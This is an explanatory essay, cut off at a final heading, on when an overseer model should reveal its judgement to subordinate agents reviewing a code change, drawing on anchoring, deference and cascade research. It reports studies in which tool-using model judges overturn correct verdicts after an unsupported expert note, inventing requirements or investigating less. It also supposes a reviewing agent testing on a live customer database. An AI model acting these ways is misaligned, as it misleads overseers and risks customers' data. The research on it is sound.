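# When an overseer model should state its view in agent deliberation

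## The overseer, its agents and three moments to speak

Developers often give a hard question to several language models at once, called subordinate agents, which examine it and report to another model, the overseer. The overseer either makes the decision itself or approves the one that the agents propose. It can usually study the question and form its own judgement too, so its designer has to choose when the agents may see that judgement. Showing it to them early can steer them away from a mistake or into one, and their reports may end up repeating the overseer's opinion. Waiting keeps their answers independent but prevents them from using what the overseer knew.

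Early groups of language models had no overseer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure in which several copies of a model, all with equal standing, answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. With three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 82%, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a majority vote without any exchange.

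In 2026 the usual arrangement is a hierarchy. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which several subagents each handle part of a task at the same time and a senior agent writes the final answer from what they send back. By the paper's standard, the senior agent has three duties: to weigh its subagents' arguments instead of counting them, to verify their claims against the record, and to relay their findings with the stated limits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each finding was new and valid.

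### Five reviewers and one code change

Suppose a programmer rewrites the code that checks login tokens in an online service, and five agents review whether the change is safe to merge into the software that customers use. One looks for security holes, one reads the tests, one follows the database queries, one measures speed, and one traces every other program that calls the rewritten code. The overseer, which has to decide, has also read the change and leans towards "safe".

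Only the agent that traces the callers has found an old phone app that still sends its tokens in a format the new code rejects. If the overseer learns this, the answer is plainly "not safe". But an agent that has already read the overseer's favourable opinion may play down the app or leave it out of its report. The overseer could equally be the one that found the app, and then staying silent would cause the harm.

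The example is close to a real product. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in a proposed change in parallel, verify what they find and rank it by severity. In one case, a one-line change that looked routine would have broken a service's authentication. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of issue, and the reviews leave the decision to approve or block a change to a human. In the example, the overseer makes that decision.

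### Before, during, after, or sealed

The overseer's view is its own judgement on the question, here "safe" or "not safe", and may include its reasons and confidence. Disclosure is the moment when the agents can first see that view, which the overseer may have formed much earlier.

If the overseer discloses its view before the review, "this looks safe to merge" appears in the instructions of all five agents, so none of them answers without having seen it. The view can then influence their answers in two ways. Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen answer on a later judgement, whoever gave it. Deference is adopting a view because of who holds it, beyond what its evidence warrants. If the overseer discloses its view during the review, it does so after the agents have begun to exchange findings, while they can still change their answers. If it does so after the review, the five answers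 are final, so its view can change the decision but not the agents' reports.

Waiting also has a drawback for the overseer. An overseer that reads five reports before making up its mind can no longer add an independent judgement, meaning one formed without seeing anyone else's. A sealed view avoids this. The overseer records its judgement before opening the reports, hides the record from the agents, and reveals it later.

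| Disclosure | Do the agents answer independently of the overseer? | Does the overseer judge independently of the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Before | No | Yes |
| During | In their first answers, if they gave them before disclosure | Only if it made up its mind before reading theirs |
| After, with no sealed record | Yes | No |
| Sealed, revealed later | Yes, until the reveal | Yes |

Researchers already use parts of this procedure, though with agents of equal rank. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), every model gives its own opinion before discussion starts, so the experimenters can track how opinions shift afterwards. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the agents write a stance, a confidence and their reasoning in every round, and the program passes on only the reasoning. An agent's reasoning still reveals its position, so an overseer that hides its verdict but shares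 its reasons has disclosed most of its view.

### What an overseer can say without giving a view

An overseer that withholds its answer can still give process direction, which means instructions on how to deliberate that do not favour an answer. Examples are "check every program that calls this code", "let the security reviewer report first" and "finish after two rounds". In his study of directive leaders, the psychologist Randall Peterson likewise distinguished those who push for an outcome from those who manage the discussion. But if the overseer asks for a check on old phone apps only when it suspects a problem there, the agents can infer its suspicion from the request. Using the same standing checklist for every change avoids this.

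Directing the process can by itself improve a group's decisions considerably, at least when the members are people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. In a standard hidden-profile task like this, the shared facts favour a wrong option and each deciding fact is known to only one member. Here, each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling it. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too fast. It did not know the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6%). They did so in 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote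 to members privately, and in the same number when it wrote to the whole group. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few groups, and the study compared the model only with having no facilitator. Arguing for an alternative is also close to stating a view, but the model picked its side because the group was leaning the other way.

If one of the five agents sets out to test the change on the live customer database, the overseer should order it to stop at once. Concern about anchoring is no reason to wait, because the order is about an action and adds nothing to the discussion of whether the change is safe. Adding "this change is dangerous" to the order would express a view on that question.

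### Who decides, and in what order the agents answer

An overseer that votes as a peer has one of the six votes in the example, plus any influence its view has on the other five. An overseer that decides can overrule all the agents and needs them only for the information they can give it, which it risks losing if it states its view early. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) compares the two roles directly. Two agents exchange three rounds of messages about how to allocate money, either as peers who decide jointly or as a vice-president who decides alone and an assistant who only advises.

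An overseer's authority can change the agents' work even when its place in the sequence stays the same. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager that could order revisions and once with a manager that could only comment. A panel of model judges rated the reports written under the comment-only manager as clearer and more useful, though the two sets did not differ in factual accuracy. The first drafts were indistinguishable, and the difference appeared with the ordered revisions. The revised reports used 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

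The order in which the agents answer also matters. In a simultaneous round, all five answer without seeing each other's answers from that round. In a sequential round, they answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. Sequential rounds can lead to a cascade, in which agents copy earlier choices and so add no information of their own. They also give the overseer more choice about when to speak, because it can take any of six places in the order. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that sequential answering substantially increased agreement between models, and that the order strongly affected how quickly they agreed. Debates between a Claude and a GPT model ended in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, and 40% of the time when GPT did.

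### The juniors-first rule

Human courts have long had rules about when the most senior judge speaks. The Mishnah, the early code of Jewish law, lets the greatest judge open in cases about money, but in criminal cases the judges begin "from the side". The translator's note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.4.7* explains that the most respected judge speaks last so that his authority doesn't sway the junior members. The rabbis of the Talmud disagreed about the principle. Rebbi took a verse of Exodus to mean that nobody may argue after the greatest judge has spoken, so the others must go first, while Rebbi Yose ben Ḥanina took it to mean that nobody may argue before him.

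Some military courts have required junior members to vote first. Old articles of war in the Maryland State Archives require court-martial votes to begin with "the youngest or lowest in commission". A US Army manual on ibiblio requires oral votes on procedural questions to be taken in inverse order of rank, and Britain's *The Armed Forces (Court Martial) Rules 2009* require the same order for service members' votes on the finding. US law, as published on FindLaw, now requires a secret written ballot, so members in effect vote simultaneously. A voting order does not by itself stop a colonel from speaking first in the discussion before the vote. These rules are evidence that institutions worried about the influence of rank, but they don't show how much voting order changes verdicts.

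### Four outcomes

The obvious way to judge the timing of a view is by accuracy, or how often the overseer merges safe changes and refuses unsafe ones. We can calculate this for the example if we have an accuracy for each reviewer and an assumption about how they copy.

Speaking first can give a model much more influence without making the group's decision much more accurate. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied sequential debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. To measure influence, they collected each side's answer without debate, then counted how often the stronger model's answer won on questions where the two sides disagreed and the debate ended on one of their answers. It won 79.84% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Accuracy over all questions was 68.78% with the stronger model first and 66.43%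 with it last. Speaking first therefore raised influence by 21 points but accuracy by little more than two, even though the stronger model was much better alone, with 62% correct against 41%. An overseer that is no better than its agents could gain the same influence and make the decision worse.

A third outcome is what information comes up in the discussion. In the example, this is whether anyone mentions the phone app. Córdova and colleagues counted how many facts about the best candidate came up that only one member had held. Groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of them on average, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Agents have trouble with this too. When Anthropic gave hidden-profile tasks to groups of four agents, most of the Claude models it tested chose the right option in only 17% to 36% of runs, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.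 Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of runs.

The last outcome is how much evidence the agents' agreement provides. If five agents answer "safe" after reading the overseer's view, their verdicts may add little evidence beyond that view. Even agents that never communicate can have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make the same mistakes, which makes counting their votes less informative. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

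A forceful overseer can also produce agreement that looks like reliability. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a surgery department of seven agents in which a chair heard the others and then ruled alone. When the chair had no prescribed manner, it gave the same ruling in all three runs for half the cases. When it was told to be autocratic or avoidant, it did so for 85% to 90% of cases. But a chair that nearly always rules one way will usually repeat its ruling across runs, and chance alone would have produced three matching rulings from these chairs in 81% to 86% of cases.

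### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that changes only when agents read the view of a model labelled as the overseer, while keeping the question, the view, its wording and the overseer's authority fixed. The evidence has to come from related studies, each of which changes something else or has no overseer.

Xu and colleagues come closest. Their stronger model moves from first to last place, but it has no title, has one vote in three, and keeps revising its answer for four rounds. The direction of the order effect is also unsettled. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) reports that agents placed later had more influence. Part of the conflict may come from two meanings of "order". Xu and colleagues separate the position of a finished answer in the text an agent reads from the order of speaking, which also changes what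 later speakers write.

Other experiments vary the speaker's rank but not when it speaks. In *EAIR* (2026), a reviewing agent receives the same wrong conclusion from a vice-president of engineering, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, found that a speaker of higher status persuaded its partner somewhat more often in all six models they tested, for instance 18.2% against 15.7% of the time with GPT-5. *Belief in Authority* (2026) attributes the effect of such labels to agents in authoritative roles keeping their positions while the others adapt.

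Studies in which a leader makes the decision suggest a limit to what timing can achieve. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the chair always spoke last and the case reports were identical, yet changing the chair's prescribed manner moved the share of rulings to operate at once from 2% to 93%. In the simulated groups of *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), leaders rarely revised their core positions, even after acknowledging the other agents' arguments. If an overseer did the same, speaking last would keep it from influencing its agents' answers, but it would still make the decision it had intended from the start.

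## How a stated view changes one agent's judgement

Suppose the overseer adds "this looks safe to merge" to the instructions of the agent that traces the callers. That agent reads no other agent's report, so any change in its answer comes from the added sentence. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for fifty years, mostly in experiments that use numbers.

### Anchoring in people

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. Each volunteer said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Paying people for accuracy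 did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust towards a more plausible value, but stop too early. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later argued that asking whether the answer could be 65 brings to mind facts that fit a high number, and that people then base their estimate on those facts. Both processes may occur, and they call for different remedies. More effort should help someone who stops adjusting too early, but it may not help someone who has recalled only supporting facts unless they use it to look for contrary ones. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found in 2000 that a suggested price had less influence on car experts who had listed reasons why it might be wrong.

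A reviewing agent could go wrong by starting from "safe" and demanding too much evidence before changing its view, or by looking mainly at programs that work with the new code and never opening the old phone app.

### Anchoring in language models

Researchers measure anchoring in a language model by asking the same question with different anchors, or with and without one. With open models, they can also read the probability the model assigns to every possible answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this with the original 10 and 65, other pairs of anchors and six small, older models. Higher anchors mostly raised the average answer, by amounts that varied widely between models. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 estimation questions, with a number in one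 version and a row of X's in the other. All four models' answers moved towards the number. The largest shifts, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, were 14% of the range of answer options for low anchors and 20% for high ones.

Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with low confidence followed an anchor even when they were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist it. If reviewing agents behave the same way, an early view is most likely to move an agent that is right but unsure. The agent that has found the phone app could easily be in that position, since it may not know whether anyone still uses the app.

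Much newer models can be hard to move with an irrelevant number. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used anchors one and a half times too high or too low and calculated an anchoring index:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. For example, if the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, and a model that answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one has an index of 0.18. When the models were told that the anchor came from a random generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95, so it nearly copied the anchor.

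Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering, resist anchors better. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) simulated price negotiations and found that they did. Of two earlier studies Jhang describes, one compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models. The other found that stronger GPT models kept following anchors even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the number.

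Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made the most direct comparison between reasoning models and versions that answer without reasoning first. He gave seven models from four families 30 short management decisions, five of them about anchoring. The anchor shifted the average chosen option by a mean of 16% of the answer scale, and the effect appeared in all seven models. Across the six biases he tested, the reasoning version was slightly more biased in every family, though the overall difference was too small to be reliable. Longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring either. But the reasoning was short, averaging about 1,600 tokens at most, so the result may not hold for an agent that works on a review for an hour.

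The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. A model can ignore a wrong number if it can recall the fact, and Jhang's screening suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol could already recall many of the answers. Kraishan's management decisions have no answer to recall. Neither does a price negotiation, though, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Judging whether a code change is safe is closer to the management decisions, because the agent has to work out the answer.

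Simple changes to the prompt have helped little or unpredictably. Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by 1.5% of the scale, less than a tenth of the effect. With only five questions, the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell to 0.34, but the larger GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

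### When following the view is reasonable

An overseer has read the code, so its opinion deserves more weight than the result of spinning a wheel of fortune. Models seem to treat informed opinions differently from arbitrary ones. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two everyday options was better for a person. Labelling an option as the randomly chosen default often had little effect on their judgement, but saying that an independent adviser had studied the person's circumstances and recommended it had a large effect.

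An agent can be right to move towards the overseer's view. Suppose the agent that traces the callers thinks there is a 70% chance that the change is unsafe. It then learns that an overseer that is right 80% of the time has judged the change safe. If the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's evidence, the odds of "safe" rise from 3:7 to 12:7. The agent should now think the change is 63% likely to be safe, and reverse its answer.

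The decision can still suffer if the overseer reads the agent's "probably safe" as independent support, because it then counts its own opinion twice. The odds become 48:7, and the overseer is 87% confident when the combined evidence justifies only 63%. To prevent this, an agent that has seen the overseer's view would have to report what it believed beforehand, or at least what it found.

*BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to separate evidence from deference. It compares a model's probability for an outcome under three prompts: one with no opinion, one in which an unspecified person predicts the outcome, and one in which the user predicts it. The difference between the last two results isolates the effect of who holds the belief. A developer could run the same test with "another reviewer" in place of the unspecified person and "the overseer" in place of the user. Giving the overseer's view some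 extra weight would be justified if the overseer is more accurate, so the developer would also need to know how accurate it has been on past changes.

### A false verdict given to judges with tools

Most anchoring experiments give the model nothing to check. A reviewing agent can open the code and run the tests, so one might expect its own findings to outweigh someone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with tool-using judges, which are models that receive the full record of another agent's work, can run code, query databases and open files, and then rule on whether the agent completed its task.

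The study used four judges and five datasets, which covered database changes, file organisation, web research, terminal tasks and bug fixes. An automatic check supplied the correct verdict for each case. Each judge ruled on every case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a short note to the instructions claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, and the judge ruled three more times. The note gave no evidence, and the verdict it cited was wrong whenever the judge's original verdict had been right.

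With each dataset weighted equally, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The worst result was for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, where the note overturned 36 of 47 correct verdicts. Because the note always contradicted the judge, it also corrected some wrong verdicts. The table pools all the cases, about 980 for each judge.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
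|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and lost the most accuracy with it. Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected, but more than half of the cases it judged were bug fixes it had produced itself. In those cases, the note led it to reverse only 3% of its correct verdicts.

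A real overseer would reduce the judges' accuracy less than this note did. The note was right only when the judge was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time, and a competent overseer should be right much more often. The experiment shows how readily the judges defer to a stated view, but how much accuracy they would lose in practice depends on the overseer.

### Three ways of going wrong

To find out why the judges changed their verdicts, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each judge's work with and without the note. The panel assigned every overturned verdict to one of three types.

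In over-trust, the judge investigates as usual, reaches the right conclusion, and then reverses its verdict to match the note. One judge confirmed that a database migration had copied all 200 customer records, observed that the expert disagreed, and deferred to the expert. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by Sonnet and 75% of those by Opus.

In hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement to justify the reversal. One task required three distinct, non-empty editing macros (stored sequences of keystrokes). The agent supplied them, and the output was correct. The judge still marked the work down because two of the macros did too little to be meaningful, but the task didn't require meaningful macros.

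Under-investigation means that the judge searches less and stops at the first sign that supports the note. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it built its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

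Under-investigation resembles selective recall in people, since the judge ends up with one-sided evidence. In over-trust, which is closer to deference, the judge already has the evidence and has stated the right conclusion, so asking it to investigate further is unlikely to help. Longer investigations by the two Claude judges ended in harmful reversals slightly more often, while the two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. These correlations are weak, and difficult cases may take longer to investigate, so this doesn't show that investigating more makes a judge more suggestible.

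An overseer can catch over-trust more easily than under-investigation by reading the agent's report. An agent that over-trusts may still describe the phone app in its findings and then conclude "safe", which the overseer can notice is a contradiction. If the agent under-investigates, nobody finds the app, so the overseer can't learn about it from the report.

### Asserting an answer and asking for a check

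The wording of the note greatly affected the judge's markings. For this part, Brown and colleagues used only Sonnet 4.6 and a more sensitive measure. The judge first marked which of seven or nine kinds of error a piece of failed work contained. It then read a note about the kinds it had not marked, and the researchers counted how many of these it now marked. When the note asserted that the errors were present, the judge marked 46% to 65% of them. When the note said that somebody had flagged the errors and asked the judge to verify them, it marked 22% to 24%.

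A judge that already has the right evidence needs a reason to rule against it. An expert's assertion may provide one because the judge trusts the expert too much. A request to check for suspected errors leaves the verdict open, so the judge can report what it found without contradicting anyone. The request still has some effect because it names those errors. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

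The effect also depended on how confident the note was and who it came from. Notes that called the errors definite led the judge to mark 62% of the remaining kinds, compared with 41% for "likely" and 22% for the most tentative wording. Assertions from a human expert had an effect of 80%, compared with 62% when no source was named and 38% when the source was an earlier model judge. An overseer that presents its view as another model's opinion may therefore influence its agents less than a human expert would. The experiment did not include a model that would also make the final decision.

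The note also had roughly twice as much effect in the instructions, where an overseer's early view would appear, as in the middle of the record the judge was reading. It had about as much effect in a final message as in the instructions.

In four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. In web research the figures were 53% and 14%. Bug fixes were the exception, with 21% for claims of failure and 36% for claims of success. Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge is hard to persuade that a fix failed when it has passed a test, and that the judge may have seen this widely used dataset in training. The bug-fix result is the relevant one for code review, because an overseer that leans towards "safe" is pushing in the direction that overturned more correct verdicts.

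### What it costs to ignore the overseer

One remedy is to tell agents to disregard other people's verdicts. Brown and colleagues tried this on Sonnet, adding one line to warn the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and tell it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. Harmful changes fell from 18% of correct verdicts to 5%, but helpful changes also fell, from 30% of wrong verdicts to 12%.

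The other remedies did worse. Making the judge cite evidence for every requirement reduced harmful changes only to 16%, while helpful ones fell to 19%. A second pass that checked whether evidence supported each verdict of failure also left harmful changes at 16%, though it kept helpful ones at 29%. A set of written rules drawn from the judge's past mistakes came closest to the one-line instruction, with 8% harmful changes and 13% helpful ones. The researchers wrote that instruction and those rules knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so both may work less well against a kind they didn't expect.

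If Sonnet's rates apply, the instruction improves the agent's accuracy only when the overseer is wrong in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the agent. For example, suppose they disagree 100 times and each is right half the time. Without the instruction, the overseer's view leads the agent to correct 15 wrong answers and abandon 9 right ones, a net gain of 6. With the instruction, the agent corrects 6 and abandons 2.5, a net gain of 3.5.

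This calculation covers one agent's accuracy and leaves out the value of independent answers. It also treats all helpful changes as equally good. Across all four judges, the note prompted a useful check that the judge had skipped the first time in about a third of these changes. In 29%, the judge simply adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

### Rank and content

The note in Brown's main experiment combined a verdict with an expert's authority. Other studies vary the two more independently. *Belief in Authority* used ChatEval, a system in which agents discuss which of two texts is better, a question that seldom has a clear right answer. An agent described as a member of the general public spoke first. The other agent had one of nine roles based on formal position (judge, foreman, management), respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) or expertise (specialist, expert, attorney).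 They alternated for 12 turns, and the researchers tracked whether the general-public agent came to agree with the other's first-turn choice.

With GPT-4o, the effect depended on whether the agent with the title took a side. When it did, agreement rose by roughly 29 to 36 percentage points between the first turn and the fourth. When it rated the texts equally, agreement fell by 31 to 36 points. Nearly all the change occurred by the fourth turn. A title without a position therefore did not increase agreement, which fits Brown's finding that a named source alone has almost no effect. The type of role mattered less. With GPT-4o on one of the two sets of texts, agreement rose by about 3 points for formal positions and 7 for the other two types. These figures include neutral choices.

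The agents in this experiment discussed freely, so titles may not explain the whole rise. Two agents that exchange arguments for several turns often move toward agreement, whatever their roles. An agent that starts out undecided also gives its partner no answer to adopt.

A clinical test in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the label's effect. Five agents handled a patient's case in sequence. The second recommended the correct treatment from clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. The fourth, an auditor, checked the plan for dangers such as allergies, and the fifth wrote the final plan. In one version, the last two agents were told in their prompts that the clinician was highly experienced, but also warned that authorities can be wrong. The final plan followed the clinician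 in 10 of 10 runs with these additions and in 0 of 10 without them.

The change from none to all is striking, but it may be specific to this case. The runs used the same clinical inputs, so they are more like one test repeated ten times than ten different tests. The researchers had also restricted the auditor to procedural checks, which left one agent free to weigh the medical arguments. The last agents faced two incompatible plans, and the label gave them a reason to prefer one.

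*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) found that authority had no consistent effect on conformity. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy or social norm, and 16 agents in each group were told that they privately opposed it. Support for the policy came with one of five levels of authority, from casual remarks by a few people to an order from the top. Averaged over eight models, 80% to 88% of the dissenters hid their opposition, depending on the level, and the rate was highest at the weakest level. Differences between levels were significant across all runs combined (p = 0.005), but six of the eight models showed no significant effect, and conformity did not rise with authority.

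This is weaker evidence against an effect of rank than it appears. The instructions told the dissenters to fit in, and 88% were already silent at the lowest level of authority, so greater authority had little room to increase silence. Each scenario also had only one level of authority, so the levels differed in topic as well as rank. And the agents were deciding whether to object to a norm in public, not whether a claim was true.

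The studies are compatible if rank matters mainly when an agent has to choose between conflicting recommendations. Huang's last two agents had to choose, while the agents in YS's groups could go along with a policy that others seemed to support. Even when an agent has to choose, the size of the effect is uncertain, because higher status made speakers only slightly more persuasive in the conversations Vijjini and colleagues tested. An agent that has found the phone app and then reads that the overseer considers the change safe is in the same position as Huang's last two agents.

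Telling the overseer that it is in charge may also make it less willing to accept an agent's correction. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), arbitrary signs of status had little influence, but explicit authority had a large influence. GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its partner in 76% of cases when the two had equal status and in 37% when it had higher status.

### Verdict, hedge or question

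An overseer that speaks before the review can phrase the same opinion as a verdict ("this is safe to merge"), a hedged verdict ("this is probably safe, but I read it quickly") or a question to check ("does any program still send tokens in another format?"). The unhedged verdict is likely to influence the agents most. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed with users more as the wording moved from a question to a statement to a firm conviction, and Brown's experiments with wording support the same conclusion.

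Hedging reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Brown and colleagues also tried a tentative note from somebody who claimed no expertise and admitted to only skimming the work. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert. Part of that difference comes from removing the claim of expertise, not from the hedging. Hedging also helps only if it matches the overseer's actual confidence. If the overseer writes "probably" before every verdict, the agents cannot tell a guess from a conclusion it has checked. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes a way to measure, without knowing the right answers, how much the certainty expressed in a prompt shifts a model's answers. Developers could use it to test their own agents.

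An overseer can ask a question to direct agents to something important while leaving the verdict to them. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates a user's stated answer from the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", and finds that for short factual questions almost all the influence comes from the answer. If this holds for code review too, an overseer could remove most of its influence on the verdict by leaving out "safe" or "not safe". The question should still be about the code rather than the agent's competence. *Not One Belief* also describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

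If the overseer itself has found the phone app, a question may be too vague. It can instead state the finding, "the old phone app sends tokens in the previous format", and leave out its verdict. The agents will probably guess which way it leans. But Brown's notes contained no evidence, so the study does not show how agents treat a specific claim that they can test. If the overseer has misread the app, the agent that traces the callers can find the mistake by opening the app's code.

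## Speaking order and cascades when the overseer goes first

If five agents review a change one after another, an opening view from the overseer can influence the last agent both directly and through the four earlier answers, which that view may have shaped. Those answers look like independent support even when they only repeat the overseer. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s and have found that it arises even among people who reason perfectly well.

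### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has one piece of private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

The code review fits this model if the agents give only their verdicts, one after another. Suppose the change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, each agent's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the agents' errors are independent. Assume for now that the overseer says nothing.

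The first agent reports whatever its evidence suggests, say "safe". The second agent can infer that evidence from the verdict. If its own evidence agrees, it also answers "safe". If its evidence points to "unsafe", the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and it picks a verdict at random.

Suppose the first two agents have answered "safe" and the third agent's evidence points to "unsafe". The first verdict gives odds of 7:3 in favour of "safe". The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After a first verdict of "safe", the second agent also says "safe" 85% of the time if the change is safe and 65% of the time if it isn't. Together the two verdicts give odds of about 3:1. The third agent's own evidence lowers them to about 1.3:1, which still makes "safe" 57% likely, so it answers "safe".

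The third agent would have given that answer whatever it had found, so the fourth learns nothing from it. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also answers "safe". Every later agent does the same, which makes this a cascade. If the first two agents disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

After two agents, the group has entered a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% the process starts again with the same odds. A long line therefore ends in the correct cascade with probability 59.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or 75.3%. For evidence that is right with probability p, the general formula is:

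probability of the correct cascade = p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

Adding more agents hardly helps. When five agents answer in turn, their majority verdict is right 75.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% if they answered simultaneously with the same evidence. Yet no agent makes a mistake by taking earlier verdicts into account. The third agent is right 74% of the time when it does so, and would be right 70% of the time if it relied on its own evidence. But anyone who uses the verdicts afterwards gets a less accurate majority than simultaneous answers would have given.

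Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year and called the result herd behaviour. He opened with an example in which 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them have evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's evidence cancels out that choice, so she follows the slight initial preference and also picks A. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same, so B stays empty.

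In Banerjee's formal model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which pays anything. Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute the model's herds on wrong options to that all-or-nothing payoff, and cite a result by Lee that a continuous range of actions normally leads people to the right choice. Finer answers would also reveal more in the code review, where a third agent that reported its probability of "safe" would write 57% after finding contrary evidence and 88% after finding supporting evidence. The fourth agent could then tell which kind of evidence the third had found, and no cascade would start.

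Sharing the evidence itself can also prevent cascades. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares the basic model with one in which people see all the earlier evidence as well as the choices. In the second model, evidence keeps accumulating and people eventually settle on the right choice. Agents that write full reports come close to this if they include findings that contradict their verdicts. But they also have to gather the evidence. According to the survey, people copy more when they can choose whether to pay for evidence of their own, and a reviewing agent faces a similar choice because gathering evidence takes tool calls. Some of the judges tested by Brown and colleagues searched less after reading someone else's verdict, and later readers could not recover the evidence those judges had never looked up.

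The model also assumes that every piece of evidence is equally reliable. An agent that can prove the phone app will stop working has much better evidence than the others and should not join a cascade. An agent that has found the app but doesn't know whether anyone still uses it is at greater risk of joining one.

### What copying the overseer costs

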